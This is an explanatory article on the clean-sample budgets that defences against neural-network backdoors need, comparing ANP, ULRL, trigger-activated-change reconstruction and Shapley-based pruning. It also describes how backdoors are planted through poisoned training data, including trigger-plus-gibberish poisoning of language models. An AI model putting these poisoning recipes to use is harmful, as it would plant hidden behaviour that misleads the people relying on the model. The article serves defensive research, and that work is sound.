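# How many samples a defender needs to detect and remove a backdoor from a neural network

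## What a backdoor is and which samples a defender may have

A backdoor (or trojan) is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a neural network and that appears only when an input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a patch of pixels in an image, a phrase in a text or another condition the attacker chooses. Without the trigger, the network behaves much like any other. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary signs correctly but classify a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign.

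Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, date the earliest demonstrations of backdoor attacks to 2017. These attacks are possible because few people who use a neural network made all of it themselves. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, describe users who train on someone else's data, send their own data to someone else's platform for training, or download a finished model. An attacker who supplies only the data has the least control, while one who supplies the finished model controls nearly everything about it.

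A defender has two tasks, detection and removal. Detection means deciding whether a model is backdoored, or which samples are triggered or poisoned. Removal means changing the model so that the trigger no longer works while the model keeps its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Both tasks usually require samples, and the defender seldom has many.

### Planting a backdoor through training data

Attackers usually insert a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training set so that the network learns the backdoor during ordinary training. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied a share of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy (or, in a second version, a small pattern of pixels), and gave the copy a false label, such as "5" for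 a picture of a 1. Then they trained a standard network on the originals and copies together. That corner is dark in every original image, so the bright pixel appeared only with false labels. The network reduced its training error by learning both to recognize the digits in the originals and to give the false label when the pixel was bright.

Gu and colleagues ran this attack for all 90 pairs of true and false digits. The poisoned networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an unpoisoned network's, and they gave triggered images the false label more than 99.9% of the time. In a later experiment with traffic signs, Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, which a defender could look for.

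The same method works on text. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, used 10,000 film reviews to train a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They inserted the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" at a random place in 100 negative reviews, relabelled these as positive and added them to the training set. When the sentence was then added to negative test reviews, the classifier labelled about 82% of them positive. With a fifteen-word version of the sentence, the figure was about 95%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed above 84%, compared with 84.5% for a clean model.

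Language models have no class labels to falsify, so the attacker poisons the text itself. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), each poisoned document starts with ordinary prose, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. With 250 of these documents in the training data, models of up to 13 billion parameters learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Some attackers instead change the model's weights directly, so there are no poisoned samples to find.

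A bright patch or an odd sentence is easy to spot for a defender who looks through the data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, therefore mixed a whole second picture faintly into each poisoned image, a trigger now known as Blended:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1 - \alpha)\,x$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $k$ is the trigger picture (a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise in the experiments) and $\alpha$ is the blend ratio, which the attacker keeps small so that the trigger is hard to notice. For a face recogniser with around 600,000 training images, 115 poisoned images were enough to make the trigger work more than 80% of the time.

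Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend every triggered image slightly with the same smooth distortion, rather than adding anything to it. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and assigned 99.55% of warped ones to the attacker's class. They also explained the attack to 40 people and asked them to sort genuine images of traffic signs from altered ones. The participants were wrong in 28% of their answers for WaNet, and in at most 7.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger. Inspecting images by eye is therefore a poor check against warps, though it is a reasonable one against patches.

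### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants ASR near zero and ACC unchanged after removal.

Papers calculate ASR differently. Guo and colleagues left out test images that already belonged to the attacker's target class. With ten equally sized classes, including those images would give a model with no backdoor an ASR of about 10%. Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only if the model's confidence exceeded 0.85, which lowers ASR. For their gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues measured how much more unpredictable the model's text became after the trigger, rather than a success rate.

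Neither ASR nor clean accuracy means much alone. A ruined model also has a low ASR. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests pruning, the deletion of parts of the network, on several object detectors. ASR fell below 50% in three of them, but only at pruning thresholds above 50% to 70%, where the detectors had also stopped working properly on clean images. Clean accuracy is an average, so it can hide a larger loss in one class. In one repair reported in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026), overall accuracy changed by 0.01 percentage points while the worst-hit class lost 1.47 points.

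The choice of measure can also make a failed removal look like a success. *When the World Lies* (2026) studies backdoors in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change so that a controller can plan. Several repairs greatly reduced the measured shift towards the attacker's chosen action when the trigger was present. But the controller still completed at most 10% of its tasks with the trigger present, compared with 67% to 82% without it. These figures exclude runs in which the repair wrecked the model.

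### Poison in the training data and poison in a batch

The training poisoning rate is the share of the model's training data that the attacker poisoned. Papers also divide by different totals here. Guo and colleagues divide by all samples, clean and poisoned. Dai and Chen divide by the number of samples in the original training set, and *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) uses the same ratio. The two methods give nearly the same rate when there are few poisoned samples (0.99% and 1% for 100 poisoned reviews and 10,000 clean ones), but the rates differ widely when there are many (33% and 50% for one poisoned sample per two clean ones).

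A modest overall poisoning rate can also mean a high rate within one class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If an attacker adds 5,000 poisoned images, all with the same false label, the poisoned images make up about a tenth of the training set and half of the images with that label.

The batch poison share is a different quantity. Once a model is in use, inputs arrive, and the defender may collect some of them into a batch. The share of triggered samples in that batch depends on how often the attacker uses the trigger, and has nothing to do with how much training data the attacker once poisoned. A model trained at a 1% poisoning rate can meet a batch that is half triggered, or months of traffic with no trigger in it. (Souly and colleagues vary what they call poison density per batch, but those are the portions in which a training run works through its data, so their figure describes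 training.)

### What the defender may hold

Defenders are most often assumed to have clean labelled samples, which are inputs without a trigger and with a correct label or answer. *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) describes a typical present-day defender as a practitioner who has downloaded a model from a public hub, can read and change its weights, and has a small clean set. The defender has neither the original training data nor a trustworthy copy of the same model to compare with. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) also assumes that the small set comes from the same distribution as the training data, which is easy to arrange on a benchmark but harder for a model that someone else trained.

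A defender can collect an unlabelled mixed batch without extra work from the inputs a deployed model receives. Some of these inputs may be triggered, but the triggered ones are not marked, and the correct answers are also missing. The defender can still try to filter out the triggered inputs or, with some methods, use the whole batch to repair the model.

A defender who trained the model may still have the training set and may have identified some of the poisoned samples in it. These samples contain the trigger, unlike clean samples. The discovery share is the fraction of all poisoned training samples that the defender has identified. If a defender had identified 20 of Dai and Chen's 100 poisoned reviews, the discovery share would be 20%. Researchers can calculate this share because they planted the poisoned samples, but a real defender knows only how many they have found, not the total.

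Sometimes the defender has a single observed failure, such as a photograph of a stop sign that the software took for a speed limit sign. This is a suspect sample, an input that the defender has reason to think is triggered or poisoned but can't be certain about. The failure could easily be an ordinary error. Nguyen and Tran's CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 585 of the 10,000 clean test images, and none of those mistakes involves the trigger. But if the failure does contain the trigger, it provides information that no number of clean images can supply.

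In the most restricted case, the defender has the model but no samples. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) includes among its comparisons CLP, a pruning method that needs no clean data or retraining, alongside methods that received 500 or 1,000 clean samples. Repairing a model requires access to its weights, so a defender who can only query it over the internet may be able to reject suspicious inputs but cannot remove the backdoor.

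A defender who has one kind of data does not necessarily have the others. *When the World Lies* leaves out every defence that requires labelled triggered data, because its defender has none. Two methods that each use 100 samples are therefore not comparable if one received clean images and the other received images that already contained the trigger.

### Clean-data budgets in numbers of images

The clean-data budget is the number of clean samples that the defender may use. Papers often give it as a percentage of the training set, which makes the actual number of samples harder to judge. CIFAR-10 is the most convenient dataset for converting these percentages to counts, because it has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes.

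| Budget on CIFAR-10 | Images | Images per class |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 250 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 500 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5 |
| One per class (0.02%) | 10 | 1 |

Experiments still commonly give the defender a few per cent of a dataset. The clean-label tests in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* use 2% of CIFAR-10, the object-detection experiments use 5%, 2.5% and 1.25% of their own datasets, and *TARE* (2026) covers the range from 1% to 100%. The same percentage can give very different numbers of images per class. GTSRB, a German traffic-sign benchmark, has about 39,000 training images of 43 kinds of sign, so 1% of it is roughly 390 images, or nine per class on average, compared with 50 per class for 1% of CIFAR-10.

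### Three ways to remove a backdoor

In fine-tuning, the defender continues ordinary training on the clean samples, hoping that the network will lose its response to the trigger as the weights change. The trigger never appears in these samples, so the training does not directly penalize that response.

To prune a network, the defender runs clean samples through it, measures how strongly each neuron activates, and deletes the least active ones, on the assumption that neurons inactive on clean inputs respond to the trigger. Fine-pruning adds a round of fine-tuning to recover lost accuracy.

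Unlearning retrains the model on triggered samples with their correct labels to counteract the trigger. This requires either triggered samples or a reconstruction of the trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reconstructs the trigger because its defender has only a few clean samples.

A defender who is unsure whether a model has a backdoor could still apply a removal method. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) calls this blind removal. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), the two existing methods that erased backdoors most thoroughly also lowered the accuracy of clean models by 20 to 31 points on average.

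### Confirming removal takes samples too

Suppose that the defender has repaired a model and knows the trigger. The obvious test is to add the trigger to $n$ fresh inputs and count how often the attack still succeeds. If it never does, the true ASR may still be above zero. With a true ASR of $p$, and inputs drawn independently, the chance of seeing no success at all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

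$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 10$, the bound is about 26%, so ten failed attacks are compatible with a backdoor that still works on one in four inputs. The bound is about 3% for $n = 100$ and about 1% for $n = 300$, the number of triggered reviews in each of Dai and Chen's tests. One success in 100 attempts raises the bound from about 3% to about 4.7%.

The bound holds only for the trigger tested. Chen and colleagues observed that ASR rises with the blend ratio, and their attacker can poison the training data with a faint trigger and later attack with a stronger one. A test with the faint trigger would not reveal the stronger trigger's higher ASR.

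The defender also needs samples to check that the repair did not harm the model. If the model's clean accuracy is around 94%, an estimate from 500 held-out images has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect a one-point loss. These images must be separate from the ones used for the repair, because the model has already been trained on those.

Researchers avoid most of this difficulty because they planted the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, they can stamp their trigger on all 9,000 test images outside the target class and measure the ASR almost exactly. A defender without the trigger cannot run this test. More clean images do not help, because a backdoored model classifies those correctly both before and after the repair. The defender can test with a reconstructed trigger, but the resulting bound applies to the reconstruction, which may differ from the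 attacker's trigger.

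## Finding backdoor neurons with 50 to 500 clean images

Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that are least active on clean images. But a neuron can be inactive for a harmless reason, such as responding to a feature that few of those images contain. A defender with only a few hundred images can learn more by disturbing the network slightly and measuring which neurons react. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, used this idea to remove backdoors and tested the method with as few as 50 clean images.

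### How a disturbance exposes the backdoor

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result on. Wu and Wang multiplied each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, and searched for the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ that most increased the network's error on clean images. They kept every $\delta$ and $\xi$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so no weight or bias changed by more than a fixed proportion.

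They did this to three CIFAR-10 classifiers, all ResNet-18s with about 11 million weights. One had no backdoor, one had a BadNets patch backdoor, and one had an input-aware backdoor, whose trigger differs from image to image. For the same $\epsilon$, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. They assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, although none of the images contained a trigger. The clean network's errors went to a class that no attacker had chosen.

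Wu and Wang explain this by noting that a backdoor neuron's output is close to zero on clean images, so it normally has no influence. If its weights and bias grow, the neuron can become active without the trigger and push the network towards the target class. This makes it easier to raise the error on clean images in a network that contains such a neuron.

Class imbalance does not account for the difference. BadNets poisoning left 7,250 training images with the target label and 4,750 with each of the others, so Wu and Wang trained a clean network on an equally unbalanced set. Under disturbance, its error rate was almost the same as that of the ordinary clean network.

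### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses the disturbance to decide which neurons to delete. Each neuron receives a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. ANP then looks for masks that solve

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m \odot w,\; b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

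Here $n$ is the number of neurons, $m$ is the list of masks, $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, and $L$ is the average classification loss on the clean images. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's own number. The coefficient $\alpha$ (no longer the blend ratio) balances the two terms.

The first term, the loss of the masked network on clean images, keeps ANP from deleting neurons the network needs. The second term is the loss under the worst disturbance within the limit $\epsilon$. ANP can reduce it by lowering the masks of neurons that cause many errors when disturbed.

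All masks start at 1. In each step, ANP takes a batch of clean images, sets $\delta$ and $\xi$ to random values, and moves them once in the direction that raises the loss. It then adjusts the masks to lower the combined loss. Wu and Wang repeated this 2,000 times with $\epsilon = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. They then set every mask below 0.2 to 0 and every other mask to 1. Setting a mask to 0 deletes that neuron's weights. The remaining weights keep their original values because ANP does no fine-tuning.

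(ResNet-18 normalises each neuron's output, which would cancel a proportional change in the weights. In such networks, ANP applies the masks and disturbances to the scale and shift that follow the normalisation.)

ANP needs the disturbance to work. When Wu and Wang set $\alpha = 1$, which removes the second term, no mask came close to zero and the BadNets backdoor kept working. With the disturbance, a group of masks fell to zero. Against a Blended backdoor, ANP deleted 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons.

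Wu and Wang argue that ANP needs little data because it adjusts only 4,810 masks, while fine-tuning adjusts 11 million weights. A small set of images constrains the masks better than it constrains the weights.

### ANP with 5,000, 500 and 50 images

In their main tests, Wu and Wang trained backdoored networks on 90% of CIFAR-10's training images and repaired them using clean images from the remaining 10%, which were new to the networks. They ran each repair five times with 5,000, 500 and 50 images.

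Four of the six attacks were BadNets, the Blended attack with random noise as the trigger, and two versions of the input-aware attack. One version had a single target class, and the other made the network assign images from each class to the next class. The last two were clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct.

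Wu and Wang compared ANP with fine-pruning, fine-tuning at two learning rates, and mode connectivity repair, which searches for a cleaner network on a path between two backdoored ones. The table gives the mean ASR followed by the mean clean accuracy over the six attacks, both in per cent. Before any repair, the mean ASR was 97.6% and the mean clean accuracy was 94.0%.

| Method | 5,000 images | 500 images | 50 images |
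|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 2.1 / 87.1 | 12.4 / 90.5 | 43.6 / 88.9 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 1.7 / 85.3 | 3.0 / 87.0 | 24.2 / 79.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 2.2 / 86.7 | 21.3 / 92.0 | 34.2 / 90.4 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 8.8 / 88.3 | 16.3 / 86.3 | 32.8 / 81.1 |
| ANP | 1.9 / 93.5 | 1.2 / 92.5 | 2.1 / 87.5 |

With 5,000 images, fine-tuning and fine-pruning removed the backdoors about as well as ANP did, but ANP's accuracy was at least six points higher. With 500 images, fine-tuning at the higher learning rate still came close to ANP on ASR but lost seven points of accuracy, compared with 1.5 for ANP. With 50 images, only ANP still removed the backdoors on average, but it lost 6.5 points of accuracy, more than fine-pruning did. Fifty images seem to be enough to find the backdoor neurons but too few to show which other neurons the network needs for ordinary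 images.

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the attack. Fine-tuning at the lower rate reduced the ASR of the single-target input-aware backdoor to about 1% with either 500 or 50 images. Against Blended, the same procedure left an ASR of 0.9% with 5,000 images, 47% with 500 and 100% with 50. Fine-pruning with the same numbers of images left 0.4%, 65% and nearly 100%. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used would have to plan for the harder case.

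Two of ANP's results with 50 images should be read with caution. Wu and Wang write that ANP always brought ASR below 5%, but they report 5.7% for Blended, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over five runs. At least one run must have left an ASR well above that mean. For BadNets, they report exactly the same mean and deviation with 50 images as with 500 (0.45% and 0.17 points), although the accuracies differ by more than three points, so this may be a copying error.

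Oddly, fine-tuning and fine-pruning both preserved more of the network's accuracy with 500 images than with 5,000. Wu and Wang conjecture that a network easily overfits to a small set and so keeps more of its original accuracy. Once it classifies all 500 images correctly, the loss is close to zero and further training hardly changes the weights. This would also explain why the backdoor survived more often with the smaller set.

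Wu and Wang didn't test the conjecture separately, and it can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell again with 50 images, which are even easier to overfit. But if it is partly right, high accuracy after fine-tuning on very few images may only mean that the repair changed very little.

### Unlearning and relearning the last layer

ANP searches every layer of the network. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) introduces ULRL (unlearn and relearn), which looks for suspicious neurons only in the last layer. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, this layer has ten neurons, one per class. ULRL first deliberately worsens the network's performance.

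Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. ULRL does the opposite on the clean images, which is called gradient ascent:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

$\theta$ is the set of all the network's parameters and $\eta$ is the step size, which was 0.01. Min and colleagues call this step unlearning, but it differs from retraining on triggered samples with correct labels. The ascent stops when the network's accuracy on the clean set falls below 20%, which is near random guessing for ten classes. In their example, a network with a Blended backdoor started with 98.8% accuracy on the clean set. Its accuracy fell to 89.8% after one pass through the set and 46.6% after two, and reached the stopping point soon afterwards.

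Min and colleagues expect the backdoor neurons to change most during the ascent, because strengthening the existing shortcut to the target class is an easy way to raise the loss. The loss on a clean image of a dog, for example, rises if the network becomes more inclined to give any wrong answer, including the target class. ULRL exploits the same weakness as ANP, but without ANP's fixed limit on how far the weights can move.

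To score each neuron, ULRL compares its weights before and after the ascent. If $\Delta w$ contains the absolute changes of all the weights in the last layer, and $\Delta w_i$ those of neuron $i$, the score is

$$s_i = \mathrm{median}\big(\,|\Delta w_i - \mathrm{median}(\Delta w)|\,\big)$$

ULRL marks a neuron as suspicious if its score exceeds a threshold, which was 3.5 in the example. Neuron 0, which represents the attacker's target class, scored 23.2. Neuron 6, which represents frogs, scored 12.4. Frogs had no special role in this attack, so neuron 6 was probably a false alarm. A false alarm does little harm, because the next step retrains the neuron rather than deleting it.

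ULRL then restores the original weights, which undoes the damage from the ascent. It gives the suspicious neurons new random weights and trains the whole network on the clean images for 20 passes with the objective

$$\min_\theta \Big[ L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{i \in S} \cos\big(w_i,\, w_i^{\text{old}}\big) \Big]$$

where $S$ is the set of suspicious neurons, $w_i$ is the current weight vector of neuron $i$, and $w_i^{\text{old}}$ is its vector in the backdoored network. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. The second term therefore penalises any return to the old weights, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly. In the example, ASR fell from 99.9% to 28% within three passes and to 0.5% by the eighth.

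#### Results with 1% of the training data

Min and colleagues tested ULRL on backdoored networks from BackdoorBench, a public library of attacks and defences, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The defender had 1% of the training set, which is 500 images for either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes. They used two network designs, PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19-BN, and compared ULRL with ANP and other defences. The table shows the average percentage ASR after repair.

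| Dataset | ANP, PreAct-ResNet18 | ULRL, PreAct-ResNet18 | ANP, VGG19-BN | ULRL, VGG19-BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.0 | 1.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| GTSRB | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 42.0 | 0.0 | 24.9 | 1.5 |

ULRL performed best on the two datasets with the most classes, where the defender had only five clean images per class. With PreAct-ResNet18, it reduced the attack success rate of every backdoor on those datasets to zero.

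On CIFAR-10, whether ANP or ULRL works better with 500 clean images depends on the network and the backdoor. ANP's average ASR of 14% on PreAct-ResNet18 comes mostly from two of the twelve attacks. One was Blind, in which the attacker tampers with the loss calculation during training, and ANP left it fully working. The other was a semantic backdoor that makes the network classify green cars as frogs, which still had an ASR of 60% after ANP. Over the other ten attacks, ANP's average ASR was below 0.8%. On VGG19-BN, ANP again failed against Blind, but its ASR over the other nine attacks averaged 1.6%, compared with almost 14% for ULRL.

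The reported success rates for the semantic backdoor are all multiples of 20%, so the test may have used only five images. If so, ULRL's rate of 0% would be compatible with a true ASR of up to 45%.

On average, ULRL raised the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 PreAct-ResNet18 networks by 0.7 points. This gain comes from networks that started low, such as the Blind one, which rose 8.9 points from 83.3%. The four networks that started above 92% each lost between 1.6 and 2.7 points.

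#### Budgets below and above 500 images

Min and colleagues also repaired CIFAR-10 networks with 50, 100, 250, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 images. With 50 or 100 images, results varied, and several backdoors, including WaNet and the input-aware attack, kept a high ASR. The researchers suspect that gradient ascent on so few images does not reliably identify the backdoor neurons, so the relearning step retrains the wrong ones. ASR fell substantially with 250 images, and results were best with 500 to 1,000. One clean-label backdoor kept an ASR of 11.6% with 500 images but disappeared with 1,000.

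Beyond 2,500 images, results fluctuated and sometimes stopped improving. ULRL's settings stayed the same as the clean set grew, so the settings, rather than a limit on how much extra images can help, may be the cause. ULRL seems to need more images than ANP, which still removed most backdoors with 50. But Wu and Wang tested ANP on a different network design and against fewer attacks, and they poisoned 5% of the non-target images for BadNets and Blended, so the two methods' minimum image counts are not directly comparable.

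### Estimating trigger-activated changes

ANP and ULRL both look for a side effect of the backdoor. If the defender had the trigger, they could measure the backdoor neurons directly by running each image through the network with and without it and recording how much each neuron's activation changed. These differences are the trigger-activated changes (TAC):

$$\mathrm{TAC}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f_i(x + t) - f_i(x)\big]$$

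where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on image $x$, $t$ is the trigger, and the average runs over clean images. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, from November 2025, estimates them without the trigger. It does so only for the layer just before the last, because any effect of the trigger in earlier layers has to pass through there.

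The estimate relies on two properties of a trigger. It changes the image only slightly, and it sends almost any image to the same class. The method therefore looks for the smallest change in activations that would send every clean image to a given class $k$:

$$s_k = \arg\min_s \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top\big(s + h(x_i)\big) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } j \ne k \text{ and all } i$$

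Here $h(x_i)$ is the vector of activations for clean image $x_i$, and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the last layer's weights for classes $k$ and $j$. Each constraint requires that, after the change $s$, class $k$ scores at least as high as class $j$ on image $x_i$. For each pair of classes, only the image where class $k$ scores lowest relative to class $j$ matters, so CIFAR-10 has nine constraints per target class, however many images there are. This step uses no labels.

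Adding clean images can only make the constraints stricter, so $s_k$ gets longer or stays the same. With very few images, the estimated $s_k$ may be too short to move other images to class $k$.

The method calculates $s_k$ for every class and looks for one that is unusually short. Backdoor training brings the boundary of the target class close to the clean images, so a smaller change is enough to reach that class. In the CIFAR-10 tests with six attacks, the target class's vector was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations shorter than the average, while the next shortest was never more than 0.55 standard deviations below the average. In a clean network, the shortest was 1.48 standard deviations below the average, so the cut-off of 2 separated all six backdoored networks from the clean one.

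To remove the backdoor, the defender fine-tunes the network to classify each clean image correctly both with and without the target class's $s_k$ added to its activations. Training with $s_k$ added substitutes for training on correctly labeled triggered images.

With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set (2,500 images), the TAC method reduced the average ASR on ResNet-18 from 99.7% to 2.4%, while accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. Most of the remaining ASR came from BadNets, which still succeeded on 10.9% of triggered images. FT-SAM, a variant of fine-tuning, did slightly better on both measures, but on GTSRB it left an average ASR of 34%, compared with 2.4% for the TAC method. Knowing the target class mainly protected accuracy. When the TAC method used a randomly chosen class's vector at each training step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.6 points lower and ASR rose to 4.7%.

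The search for one unusually short vector assumes that the backdoor has a single target class. An all-to-all attack, which makes the network classify images from each class as the next class, has ten target classes on CIFAR-10, so no single class necessarily stands out. ANP doesn't assume a single target, and with 500 images it reduced the ASR of the all-to-all version of the input-aware attack to 0.9%.

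### Choosing a threshold without triggered images

ANP produces a list of masks, and the defender has to choose the threshold below which to prune neurons. A threshold that is too low leaves backdoor neurons in place, and one that is too high removes neurons the network needs. A researcher who has the trigger can prune at many thresholds, measure ASR each time and keep the one that works best. *TARE* points out that ANP's results on BackdoorBench depend on choosing the threshold this way, using attack success on the test set.

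So an ANP result reported for a budget of 500 clean images may also depend on thousands of triggered test images, which a real defender lacks. The final ASR is then measured on those same images, which makes it look better than it would on new ones. This probably applies to the ANP figures in the ULRL comparison, since Min and colleagues used BackdoorBench's version of ANP.

*TARE* measured how much the choice of rule matters by running ANP on networks trained with at most ten poisoned images, which therefore had no backdoor to remove. When the rule could use attack success, ANP lowered their clean accuracy by an average of 2.49 points over eleven training runs (95% interval 0.39 to 4.60). Under a rule that could not use it, the loss was 6.44 points. For networks trained by the benchmark's WaNet procedure, the loss was 1.78 points under the first rule and 6.79 under the second. *TARE* had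 incorrectly predicted, in a registered prediction, that the two rules would agree to within one point.

A plausible explanation for the increase is that attack success is already near zero in a network without a backdoor. A rule based on attack success therefore doesn't need to prune heavily, while a rule without this information may delete many neurons before it stops. The figures measure only the loss of accuracy, not how well the second rule removes a backdoor that is present. But they matter for blind removal, since a clean model could lose more than six points of accuracy even though it has no backdoor to remove.

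Wu and Wang used the same threshold, 0.2, for every attack, after finding that four network designs with a BadNets backdoor all had low ASR and high accuracy for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5. They needed triggered images to find that range, but later defenders could reuse 0.2 without any, if it also works for their networks.

The evidence for this is mixed. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* also tests ANP with a threshold of 0.2 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, but with $\epsilon$ at 0.3 instead of 0.4 and with 2,500 clean images. ANP reduced the ASR of BadNets, WaNet and the input-aware backdoor to below 3%, but three other backdoors kept an ASR above 90%. One of these was Blended, which Wu and Wang had reduced to 0.5% with only 500 clean images. The two Blended experiments also differ in trigger picture and poisoning rate, so the cause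 of the discrepancy is unclear.

Clean accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing settings. Wu and Wang tested a Blended backdoor with 500 images, varying $\epsilon$ and the number of steps used to find the worst disturbance. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the ASR after repair was 0.5% with one step and 31% with ten. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it was 65% with one step and 0.9% with ten. Accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 94.3% in all eight combinations and was highest in the one that left an ASR of 31%, so a defender who chose by accuracy alone would have picked that setting.

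ULRL has a similar problem. Min and colleagues report that a higher learning rate removes several of the backdoors that survived on VGG19-BN, with little loss of accuracy. But a defender without the trigger would not know that those backdoors had survived, so they would have no reason to raise the rate.

Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings on a known attack. The defender would plant a BadNets backdoor in their own network, find the settings that remove it, and apply them to the suspect network. To support this, Wu and Wang show that ASR responds to $\alpha$ in much the same way for BadNets, Blended and a clean-label attack. The defender could make all the triggered images this requires, but would also need enough data to train a comparable network, which for CIFAR-10 means far more than 500 images.

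## Removal with one image per class or no images

ANP works poorly with one image per class, or ten images in total on CIFAR-10. *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (Chai and Chen, 2022) applied ANP's disturbance to a network with a BadNets backdoor. With ten images, the network's predictions no longer favoured the target class but were spread almost evenly over all classes, so the disturbance did not reveal the backdoor.

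Two methods from 2021 and 2022 reconstruct an approximation of the trigger, then measure which neurons or weights respond to it. Other methods from the same period use no images.

### The Shapley value of a neuron

*Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, to calculate how much each neuron contributes to the backdoor. The neurons are the players and the ASR is the winnings.

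Deleting one neuron at a time and recording how far the ASR falls is simpler, but it is misleading when neurons can replace each other. Suppose a network has three neurons, A, B and C. Its ASR is 100% with all three or with only A and B, 90% with only A and C, and 60% with only B and C. A or B alone gives 60%, and C alone gives 0%. Deleting only B lowers the ASR by just 10 points because A and C can almost replace it, even though B can produce a 60% ASR by itself.

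The Shapley value avoids this by averaging the fall in ASR from deleting each neuron over every possible order of deleting all the neurons one by one.

| Order of deletion | Fall from deleting A | Fall from deleting B | Fall from deleting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 60 | 40 | 0 |
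| Average (Shapley value) | 55 | 40 | 5 |

The three values add up to the full ASR of 100%. They show that B matters almost as much as A, and deleting those two removes the backdoor. In general, the Shapley value of neuron $i$ in a network of $n$ neurons is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\Big[v\big(R_i(O)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(R_i(O)\big)\Big]$$

where $O$ runs through all $n!$ orders, $R_i(O)$ is the set of neurons that come after $i$ in the order, and $v(S)$ is the ASR when only the neurons in $S$ remain.

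### Sampling the orders

Ten neurons already have 3.6 million possible orders, so Guan and colleagues average over a random sample. They also use two shortcuts.

Deleting a small share of the neurons usually makes the ASR collapse, so Guan and colleagues stop working through an order once the ASR drops below a threshold, such as 20%. The remaining neurons receive no score for that order, because a zero would unfairly lower the average of any backdoor neuron that happened to come late. In the three-neuron example, C would receive no score in the two orders where A and B come first. Its average would rise from 5 to 7.5, but the ranking would stay the same.

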